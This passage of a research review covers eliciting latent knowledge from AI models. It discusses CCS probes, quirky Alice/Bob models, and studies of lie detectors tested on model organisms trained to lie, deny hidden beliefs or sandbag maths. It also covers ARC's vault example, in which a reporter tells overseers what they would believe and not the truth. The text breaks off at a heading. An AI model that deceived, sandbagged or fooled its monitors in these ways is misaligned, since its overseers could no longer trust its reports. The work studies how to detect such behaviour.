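On average over five models and ten datasets, CCS matched the gold labels 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, matched 67.2%, and a probe trained on the labels matched 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to push the models towards wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A solution to ELK would need to stay accurate in this way when the model's answers get worse, but this result comes from a single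 model.

### Other things that are consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't single out truth. Let $h(q)$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter *z*, with the value 1 or 0. Suppose a probe outputs $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. Its loss is

$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0,$$

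which is the lowest possible, and its answers depend only on the letter *z*.

They also proved that for any probe, even an imperfect one, and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers with the same loss. Their proof uses a slightly corrected loss, but the point is easier to see with the original. Both terms of the original loss treat $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$ alike, so swapping the two values for any chosen questions reverses the answers to those questions without changing the loss.

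The theorems do not show that CCS will find such probes in practice. A linear probe can detect only properties that the model represents in a suitable form, and a model probably has no direction for the letter *z* in a question. Of the properties that are available, CCS tends to find the most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the hidden assumption that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts and that the next most prominent is knowledge.

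Farquhar and colleagues tested this assumption by adding distractions to the prompts. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews labelled positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The CCS probes then identified the review's sentiment no better than chance, but many of them identified the random word perfectly.

Next, Farquhar and colleagues inserted the opinion of a character, Alice, which was randomly positive or negative for each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, they did so only after the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the last word of the text matched the word Alice had used, so the result doesn't establish that CCS found a representation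 of Alice's beliefs. The prompt also said that everyone copies Alice's answers, which gave the model good reason to predict agreement with her.

A third experiment removed the matching words. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed an anti-capitalist character, Alice, who answered wrongly whenever the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, then gave the wrong answer for companies but stayed accurate on other topics. This is closer to a real confusion between truth and a character's answers, but the evidence is weaker because two simpler methods that ignore consistency mostly gave the right answers, and the effect did not appear in the instruction-trained model.

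In these experiments the researchers could tell what a probe had found because they had inserted the distraction and knew the gold labels. Someone using CCS on questions that nobody can answer could judge the probe only by its loss. Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency conditions won't solve the problem, since the beliefs of a character or a political group can be as consistent as the model's own. Burns has suggested that there may be few such features, so people could examine each one. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a model needs to represent the views of a great many people to predict text from the internet, though neither side has counted the features.

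### Alice, who is right, and Bob, who is not

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had better grounds for saying what their models knew. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models that answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 35 + 41 = 76 and accepts 35 + 41 = 86. In a dataset of product reviews, he calls a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

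Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would give Bob's wrong answers, while one that had learned to read the correct answer would go on giving it. They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

$$\frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}} .$$

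The floor comes from a probe trained to give Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from a probe trained to give the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, an ordinary supervised probe that received both texts of a contrast pair, recovered 89% of the gap between the two. When Mallen and colleagues trained it only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75%. Its AUC in that test was 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

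Scores varied across datasets. On hard science questions, the same probe recovered only 40%. On the datasets about capital cities and authors, the models had barely learned Bob's errors, so the floor and ceiling were too close together for the score to be very informative.

Probes on middle layers usually matched the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose probe achieved at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over guessing on the kind of questions it was trained on. This rule needs no labels for Bob's prompts, so researchers could apply it where they don't know the truth.

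CCS recovered 54% of the gap on the harder test when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from all the questions, as its designers intended. It was also sensitive to wording. With one model, varying the phrasing of the prompts reduced its score from 67% to −1%, while the best supervised probe fell only from 87% to 83%. In its favour, CCS rarely learned to follow the model's output.

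Grading a method on the quirky models relies on the assumption that a model knows the correct answer even when it answers as Bob. There is some evidence for this. A probe trained with the correct labels on Bob's prompts did almost as well on hard questions as one trained on Alice's (AUC 0.862 against 0.867), so the information is still present. But Mallen and colleagues had fine-tuned the models to give the correct answers for Alice, which is partly why the labels match what the models know. An ordinary model's knowledge might not match the labels.

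Probes trained on Bob's answers also failed to follow the model's output when tested on Alice's prompts, which suggests that the models represent Bob's answers on those prompts too. If both sets of answers are present in both settings, the researchers' labels determine which set counts as "knowledge" and which as "error".

The design also assumes that the model is truthful on the questions people can check. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might instead always predict what people would say, or use some other procedure that gives false answers only on questions people can't check.

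### Is the model lying?

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the main obstacle to evaluating these detectors is a lack of examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Whether a statement is deceptive in this sense depends on the system's beliefs and goals, so researchers can't label it just by checking whether it is true.

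Deception doesn't always require reasoning about what others think. A stick insect deceives birds without doing anything, and a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may simply have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player who bluffs is acting on a theory of what the other players will think. One can test the dog by seeing whether it changes its behaviour when its owner is plainly sceptical. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users with a certain name is probably more like the dog than the poker player, and so are the quirky models when they answer as Bob. If so, their answers are poor examples of strategic deception, but they can still be used in an ELK experiment, which only needs the model to know the answer it doesn't give.

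Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who knows of a security breach and has to answer the President's questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but wrote its answer in the style of a novel, describing its posture and the adrenaline in its veins. MASK labels this as dishonest. But the model may have taken the prompt as a request for fiction, and an author who writes a lying character isn't lying. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the writer of such prompts probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher.

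A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. When they then told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always still claimed to be Qwen. With the MASK characters, or when the instructions said "Pretend you are Qwen", the same request usually led the model to identify itself as Gemini again. The best explanation seems to be that the plain instruction had changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was honest. A researcher might still label that claim a lie, because without those instructions the model says it is Gemini.

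A researcher can make a scenario more believable so that the model won't treat it as fiction, but this also makes the scenario more likely to change the model's beliefs.

Even when the facts are clear, a label can miss a made-up claim if it covers only part of the answer. In another MASK scenario, a church's AI assistant knows about a rodent infestation. Asked whether the staff are aware of any rodents, a model answered that they were, but made up the claim that the rodents were nowhere near the sanctuary. MASK counted the answer as honest because it checks only whether the answer contradicts one chosen fact, that the staff know about the rodents.

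Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it has that belief. This works quite well for animals, because we have a good idea of what they want and can infer what they believe from what they do. With language models, we are unsure both what they want and what they believe. Their beliefs also change with the context, and in a conversation their only actions are statements. If a model contradicts an earlier statement, we often have no other evidence of which of the two it believed.

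### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find all of them useful but incomplete.

One approach is to look for *known falsehoods*, statements that a model makes while believing the opposite, whether or not it intends to mislead. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a strategic deceiver will usually need to state some. But the label depends on what the model believes, so role-play and changed beliefs are still problems. It is also unclear whether a line in a story counts as a false statement.

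Labels can also come from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt that its response should be labeled deceptive. However, this method labels a deceptive response as honest if the model doesn't write down its intent. It also can't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of text about deception, because every positive example contains such text.

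Researchers can also train a belief into a model, for instance by fine-tuning it on many invented documents that treat a claim as fact. This works less well for implausible claims. Researchers then have to check that the model believes the claim, which is the original problem again. If they also train the model to deny the belief, they can no longer check by asking it. Smith and colleagues think beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender, are more promising.

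Researchers can also study apparent deception that nobody arranged, particularly in models that act as agents. An agent's actions can contradict its words, which is better evidence of deception than two conflicting statements. But there are many competing explanations for what a model does in a real task, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all.

The last approach is to train a detector on simple cases and hope that it works on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object that without examples of strategic deception to test it on, nobody could tell whether it had worked. They don't claim that it will fail.

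They also propose an evaluation that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally good players compete in a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets a lie detector. If that player wins more than half the time, the detector must be useful. The test could still mislead because, in many of these games, a player's role predicts when they lie, and the detector could learn to recognise the role instead of the lie.

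### Checking the belief first

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. The researchers try to verify that belief before they test any detector. They first reviewed seven families of *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a hidden property, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

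Existing labels also had more ordinary faults. One popular dataset labels an answer as a lie if a model gets a multiple-choice question right when asked neutrally and wrong when told that the answer would help someone do harm. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the dataset, and it disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. Llama 3.3 70B, the basis of many model organisms, also confessed to hidden behaviours it didn't have on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, even without special training. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

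Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 organisms on two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They described a hidden behaviour in a prompt, collected the model's reasoning and answers, discarded examples where the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, and fine-tuned the model on the rest without the prompt. One organism believes that every user is female. When asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and uses the feminine form, *contente*. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, and then does so.

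Each model was trained on this reasoning, so it could have learned to recite it. Cooney and colleagues therefore also tested the organisms on new tasks where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. Organisms with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer. Organisms trained to do badly on maths questions in English reasoned about doing so in 94% of cases. These results are fairly strong evidence of belief, but they cover only six of the 13 organisms. For the other seven, which have hidden behaviours such as inventing academic citations, the evidence is mainly the written reasoning.

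For comparison, they created a set of *prompted* lies, in which instructions lead a model to answer trivia questions falsely. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They tried four detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters:

- a judge, which is another language model that reads the reasoning and the answer;
- the Apollo probe, which reads the model's internal state while it answers;
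- the Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the internal state when the model replies to the question of whether it has just lied;
- a classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Mislabeled answers may account for some of this. A weak model is more likely to have got a trivia question right by luck, in which case its wrong answer under instructions isn't a lie. The judge's lowest scores, between 0.52 and 0.60, were on four models that answer without writing out their reasoning, so the judge's trend also depends on how much text it had to read.

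On the trained organisms, the three detectors other than the judge did much worse. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
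| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

By AUC, the Did-You-Lie probe was no better than the Apollo probe, although Cooney and colleagues emphasise that it retained the most signal. Balanced accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold a detector uses to separate lies from honest answers, which they set using ordinary conversations. The Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold was in the wrong place.

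They also gave an untrained model the instructions they had used to create the organisms with beliefs about gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did no better than chance, so training can't be the only reason they failed. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on these prompted versions, and Cooney and colleagues attribute its lower score on the trained ones to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents a lie, or some of the trained denials may have been habits and not lies. If they were habits, a detector that correctly ignored them would score lower, because they are labeled as lies.

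The judge did best on the trained organisms, at 0.82. Cooney and colleagues say this is partly an artefact of selecting examples in which the belief was visible in the reasoning, which is what the judge reads. They concede that the problem is more general, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies that some method can already detect.

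Testing a detector only on lies that can be verified could greatly inflate its score. Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and 60 of them can be verified from its reasoning. A detector catches 50 of those 60, but only 10 of the other 40. Its score on the verified lies would be 83%, but it catches 60% of all the lies. Nobody could correct the score, because the 40 unverified lies would have no labels. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they might still be useful alongside other evidence.

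### What would make an internal state a belief?

Grading a method on what a model believes is difficult partly because we must decide what the method would have to find. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal state a belief. Roughly, the state should tend to match the truth (accuracy), respect logical relations between statements (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity) and help determine what the model says (use). A state can meet each criterion to a degree, and the better it meets them overall, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

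Herrmann and Levinstein, unlike Smith and colleagues, look for beliefs inside the model. Economists can find out how likely a person thinks something is by paying for accurate forecasts. A language model can't collect the money and may not be motivated by it, but researchers can inspect and alter every number it computes. Smith and colleagues accept that an explicit internal representation might be enough for a belief, but deny that it is necessary, since a system could behave as if it had a belief without storing it in any one place. If they are right, a method that looks for such representations could miss a belief that the model has.

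The criteria help explain why the earlier results fall short. CCS looks for coherence between a statement and its negation, but Farquhar and colleagues showed that many other things are coherent in that way. The probes on quirky models were accurate and worked on both Alice's and Bob's prompts, but the evidence that the models use the probes' directions is weaker. Mallen and colleagues reversed the model's internal state along those directions and checked whether its answers changed. The effects were relatively small in the middle layers, where the probes read the correct answer best.

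Accuracy is the easiest criterion to test, but it requires gold labels, and researchers have reliable ones only for questions that people can answer. On those questions, what people believe is nearly always true, so an accurate internal state could represent either the truth or what people believe.

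## Can labels separate an honest translation from a prediction of what people would say?

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) showed in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how serious this ambiguity could become if a model understood things that people don't. The report's main example is still the standard one. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on theoretical problems in AI alignment.

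### A diamond in a vault

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its main component, the *predictor*, is a model that receives footage from a camera in the vault and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many of these plans and carries out one whose predicted video people would approve of. Most plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people might approve one in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing fake, or tampers with the camera.

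The predictor could hardly predict the video correctly in such a case unless its internal state somehow reflected the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter that uses that state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly when they can't be sure.

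This training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* works out where the diamond is from the predictor's state and expresses the result in human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond is at any point inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. If the thief has left a perfect fake, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

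### Why the labels don't help

People can label only the situations they understand, and in those situations what a person would conclude matches what happened. A reporter that translates honestly and one that predicts what people would say therefore give the same answers and have the same loss. They will also have the same accuracy, F1 and AUC on labelled questions held back from training, because those questions come from the same kind of situation.

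If the labels contain mistakes, a simulator that predicts those mistakes scores higher than the translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside. They think careful procedures could make errors very rare, for instance by penalising an answer only if a person is confident that another one is better. And if training favoured the translator when the labels were perfect, it would probably still do so with a few errors.

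They also consider ways to label harder situations. Someone could operate the vault herself, try to fool an observer, and then label what she did. A reporter that simulated the observer would get some of these cases wrong. A reporter that made the best possible use of everything people know would get them right, but it would still miss a trick based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but explaining something to people may take far more computation than training a network to predict it.

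As a last resort, people could adopt whatever description of the world best predicts the videos. That description might not include diamonds, and then people could label only the videos. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching a model's description of the world to ours *ontology identification* and regard it as a central part of ELK.

### Two descriptions of one world

Symbols make the difference between the reporters easier to see. Let $S$ be the set of possible histories of the world as people describe them, $P$ the probabilities people assign to those histories, and $O(s)$ what an observer would see in history $s$. The predictor has its own histories $S'$, probabilities $P'$ and observation function $O'$. The two descriptions share only the set of possible observations, such as videos.

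Let $A(q, \cdot)$ turn probabilities over human histories into an answer to question $q$. Given an observation $\omega$, the human simulator computes

$$A\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s) = \omega)\big).$$

The direct translator also needs a map $c$ from the predictor's histories to human ones, and computes

$$A\big(q,\; c\,[\,P'(s' \mid O'(s') = \omega)\,]\big),$$

where $c$ gives each history's probability to its translation.

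Christiano and colleagues give the example of people who believe that flu comes from *miasma*, or bad air, and a predictor that represents flu as coming from a virus. After a party, someone asks the reporter whether there was miasma. The predictor's histories contain no miasma, but the virus produces the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma, so $c$ should translate "virus" as "miasma". It should not translate "poison" that way, even when people would mistake a poisoning for miasma.

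Suppose people think that any party has a 9% chance of miasma and a 1% chance of an unseen poisoning, and that either would make the guests ill. If the guests fall ill and nobody saw a poisoner, people put the probability of miasma at 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 90%. The predictor uses the timing of the illness, but people don't, because they don't know that this poison works within an hour and flu takes days.

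| Observation | Predictor's history | Translator: miasma? | Simulator: miasma? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody falls ill | neither | no | no |
| Guests fall ill two days later | virus | yes | yes |
| Guests fall ill within an hour, poisoner seen | poison | no | no |
| Guests fall ill within an hour, nobody seen | poison | no | yes |

The reporters disagree only in the last case, which people would either leave unlabelled or label wrongly.

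Miasma does not exist, so the translator's "yes" in the second case is correct only in the sense that it applies the human category when whatever underlies it is present. Christiano and colleagues would not count a mistake about miasma against a proposal, because the theory is too crude to determine the right answer. They consider only "narrow" questions, whose answers would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. Even for those, they say they have no precise way to specify the translation or to explain why one should exist. Many of the categories that researchers use to grade interpretability methods, such as PropBank's numbered roles, may be more like "miasma" than "diamond".

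### Which reporter is simpler?

If the labels don't favour either reporter, the outcome depends on which one is easier to learn. The translator may lose any advantage in simplicity as the predictor grows, because the kind of dictionary it needs may have to grow too, while the simulator's theory of how people reason stays the same size.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. Fixed rules determine each cell's next state from its current state and the number of its living neighbours. In their example, people in this world can see only the total number of living cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. They know a few kinds of object by size and behaviour, such as one that moves diagonally. The predictor tracks individual cells.

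To find an object in the predictor's state, the translator has to store the object's exact pattern of cells. That is easy for an object of five cells, but an irregular object of a million cells could need a million entries. The simulator has to store only the fact that the object moves diagonally, whatever its size. The example is artificial, but it shows that the honest translator could be more complicated than the simulator. The simulator might also be able to reuse parts of the predictor, which has to model people anyway if they affect what the camera will show.

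### Penalties that might favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues develop their proposals through a game in which a "builder" suggests a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" looks for a possible predictor, however unlikely, for which that method would fail. Most of the proposals add a penalty to the reporter's loss for a property that the simulator is expected to have and the translator is expected to lack.

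A penalty on complexity fails if the predictor is large enough, as in the Game of Life. Training a separate reporter for each kind of question doesn't solve the problem, because even one concept may have a very long translation.

They next consider a penalty on computation time. The simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning, while the translator can look up results the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables, just looking at the relevant ones could take longer than reasoning as a person would. This counterexample is weaker because it works only if the human reasoning in the training examples is easy. Christiano and colleagues think a clever choice of examples might give the translator a lasting advantage.

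Another penalty applies to reporters that use the later stages of the predictor's computation. The simulator needs the predicted video, which is computed last, while the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief took the diamond. But this penalty can favor a third reporter, which answers "yes" as soon as it can establish *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that people will think so. Suppose a thief first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once he has tampered with it, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, although it isn't yet settled whether he will steal it, so the third reporter finishes before the translator does.

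Another option is to penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. This would penalize the simulator, which works with any predictor that produces videos, but not the translator, which depends on the details of one predictor. However, a simulator could avoid the penalty by containing a description of the right predictor and giving nonsensical answers when connected to any other. That description can be short if the predictor follows a few simple rules.

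The most promising proposals check whether answers about different situations are consistent with each other. Suppose a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, and the vault succeeds 1% of the time. People think there is also a 1% chance that tampering makes the diamond look safe. Some plans include an odd step, such as reading the same memory location repeatedly, which people notice but don't understand. This step can corrupt the camera, so the predictor assigns a 49% chance of tampering to plans that include it.

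With these plans, the diamond looks safe in about half of the predicted videos. The simulator explains each of those videos as a person would, as either tampering or a successful defence, with about equal probability. Across all the plans with the odd step, it therefore reports tampering about 25% of the time, a successful defence about 25% of the time, and both together well under 1% of the time. If the two were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time, and its reports of the two are independent. Penalising the unexplained negative correlation would therefore favour the translator, without requiring any labelled cases of hidden tampering.

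A more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to hide the correlation. This would require predicting the direction in which people's expectations are wrong, but a model slightly better than the human one might be enough for that while using much less computation than the full predictor. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way to cheat always exists, because several accounts of the world can be equally consistent, though the ELK report describes its argument here as "very far from watertight". Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem with CCS.

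The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new ideas. One entry, described in its *ELK prize results*, uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. The simulator has to give the same answers in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn this reward by responding to any difference between the two internal states, even one unrelated to the diamond.

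These counterexamples show that none of the penalties guarantees an honest reporter, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce a simulator. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for every possible predictor at perhaps 50%. The probes on quirky models mostly kept giving correct answers on harder questions, which is some reason for optimism about ordinary cases. However, people could answer all of those questions, so the experiments did not test translation from an unfamiliar ontology. If Christiano and colleagues had to use such a system at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering.

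### Making every label come out true

If one of these proposals did exclude the simulator, the reporter would have to translate. The reporter would assign each word to some part of the predictor's state and answer "yes" when the sentence was true under that assignment. The labels still might not show that it had found the right assignment.

Logicians call such an assignment an *interpretation*. Gödel's completeness theorem says that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes all of them true. This holds even if the sentences are wrong about the vault. For a short list of simple answers, the interpretation needs just a few objects, and a large network has plenty of parts that could serve as those objects. A reporter could therefore predict what people would say and then construct an interpretation that makes it true. It would have the form of a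 translator but give the same answers as the simulator.

More labels can rule out features that match by chance. If a predictor's state had 10,000 independent yes-or-no features, each active half the time, about ten of them would match any ten labels by chance (10,000/2¹⁰). With a hundred labels, this would be extremely unlikely, at least for single features. But a feature for "people who see this video will believe the diamond is there" would match every label, however many there were.

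The philosopher Hilary Putnam used results of this kind, around 1980, to argue that the truth of our sentences can't determine what our words refer to. Let $I(a)$ be the thing that the name $a$ refers to, and $I(F)$ the set of things that the predicate $F$ applies to. Now shuffle all the objects with any one-to-one rearrangement $\pi$:

$$I'(a) = \pi(I(a)), \qquad I'(F) = \{\pi(x) : x \in I(F)\}.$$

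Then "$a$ is $F$" is true under $I'$ exactly when it is true under $I$, and the same holds for more complicated sentences. If $\pi$ swaps the diamond with the camera, then under $I'$ "the diamond" refers to the camera and "is made of carbon" applies to the camera instead of the diamond, so "the diamond is made of carbon" is still true.

A complete shuffle like this would be harmless in a reporter, because the reporter would give the same answer to every question as it would under the intended interpretation. ELK therefore requires a way to exclude interpretations that agree with the intended one on the labelled questions but disagree on the others, which doesn't require solving Putnam's general puzzle about reference.

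The best-known reply to Putnam is that causes fix what words refer to. "Diamond" refers to diamonds because dealings with diamonds led people to use the word. Putnam objected that this is just more theory, since "cause" needs an interpretation too. His critics answered that the causal connection itself fixes the reference, not any statement about it. This reply suggests an experiment on neural networks, in which researchers alter the part of the state that supposedly represents the diamond and check whether the predicted video changes as it would if someone had moved the diamond. An interpretation made up to fit the labels would probably fail this test. One that takes "diamond" to mean "whatever makes the camera show a diamond" would be harder to rule out, because altering the part of the state it picks out would also change the video.

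David Lewis replied in 1984 that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others, and that words refer to the most natural candidates that fit how people use them. In training, this means preferring simple interpretations. But a category that is natural to people may be very complicated in terms of the predictor's state, in which case the counterexample to the complexity penalty applies again.

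What a word refers to may also depend on its history. A diagram of the solar system and an old-fashioned diagram of an atom can have the same structure, so a reader may have to know where a diagram came from to tell what it depicts. Researchers could follow each representation from the point in training where it first appears, when the network is simpler and easier to interpret. This would give them evidence that labels don't provide, but only if interpretability methods can recognise a new concept when it forms.

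### What ARC did next

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) next tried to avoid the need for a dictionary. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the problem of telling a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to. The idea is to collect cases without tampering, find out why the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond in those cases, and raise an alarm when a new video looks the same but the usual reason doesn't apply. People would have to label only cases they trust, and nobody would have to find the concept "diamond" in the predictor's state. But someone would have to define "reason". ARC worked through a simple case, using the reasons for correlations in a model's output to identify gliders, the small diagonally moving patterns in the Game of Life.

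This approach is now "mostly on the back burner", according to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, because nobody has managed to turn it into a precise mathematical conjecture. Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling, described in its *Competing with sampling*. Researchers usually estimate a network's average behaviour by running it on many random inputs. ARC wants to calculate the estimate from the network's weights at least as accurately for the same amount of computation. It conjectures that this is possible for every architecture, on average over random weights, and calls the conjecture the *matching sampling principle*.

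This matters for ELK because a sample can't show how a model behaves in situations unlike those in the sample. A reporter that is honest only where people can check its answers would pass any test made of checkable questions, but analyzing how it computes those answers might expose it. So far, ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for simple networks with random weights. For trained networks, such an algorithm would have to account for the structure that training adds to the weights, and ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to do that.

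Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *returning to arc*, he writes that its plan depends on two assumptions: everything a network does has a good explanation, and finding that explanation is not much harder than training the network. He thinks the first is very likely true and the second is more likely false than true. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

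Researchers can check an estimate of a network's average output against a very large sample, without human categories. But the full plan is to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic, which requires a mathematical definition of which outcomes are good or bad. The Alignment Research Center post calls this the most neglected part of the agenda.

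## Do models have concepts that people lack?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider the possibility that some concepts in a model's ontology cannot be translated into ours. Let $C_M$ be the set of concepts available to a model and $C_H$ the set available to people. The concepts in $C_M \setminus C_H$ belong to the model alone. Some of these may be *alien concepts*, which affect the model's computation but which people could not understand no matter how good the explanation.

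A model's concept can be new to people and still be one they can learn. A beginner at chess lacks the concept of a pin (a piece that can't move without exposing a more valuable one), but she can learn it from a few examples. Categories that split or merge familiar ones are even easier to understand, because people can describe them by combining existing words.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpretability can succeed only if alien concepts are rare or unimportant. The *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is their name for the conjecture that this condition holds. Under the strong form, people could understand everything important to an AI system's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. Under the weak form, this is true for most of the behaviour. They base the idea on the theory of computation, in which any general-purpose computer can simulate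 any other. But they give no argument for the conjecture and leave open which systems it covers.

Their definition also doesn't distinguish between describing a concept in words and learning it. Many people can recognise a composer's style without being able to say what it consists of. If people could learn to recognise a model's concept but not to describe it, the concept would be untranslatable but still comprehensible.

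### Human concepts in a program that never saw a human game

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network rates positions and suggests moves to guide a search through possible continuations. We would expect language models to pick up human categories because they learn from human writing, but AlphaZero had no such source. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found many human concepts in its network.

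McGrath and colleagues took some of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for concepts such as king safety and piece mobility. They added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They then trained linear probes for these concepts on every layer of AlphaZero, at many stages of its training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. For many concepts, probes did badly on the raw board and on the untrained network, but probes on the network improved rapidly after about 32,000 of the million training steps. AlphaZero also came to assign the pieces roughly the same values as people do.

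Human chess concepts only partly matched what AlphaZero's network represented. As AlphaZero grew stronger late in training, Stockfish's scores for threats and material became harder to predict from the network. McGrath and colleagues also used an unsupervised method to find recurring patterns in the later layers, but they could not explain most of these patterns.

McGrath and colleagues found a plausible explanation for some of the probes' mistakes. The largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score included 12 positions that the probe rated as better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. McGrath and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's network has to look slightly ahead, whereas Stockfish's formula doesn't need to because Stockfish's search does that. If so, the evaluation counted the probe as wrong on positions where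 AlphaZero's assessment took more into account than the label did.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) reports a similar decline in another strong chess network. Detectors identified human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. These scores don't show that the deeper representations are "alien", as the paper describes them. A network close to choosing its move may have discarded information it no longer needs, or stored it in a form that the detectors miss.

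### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

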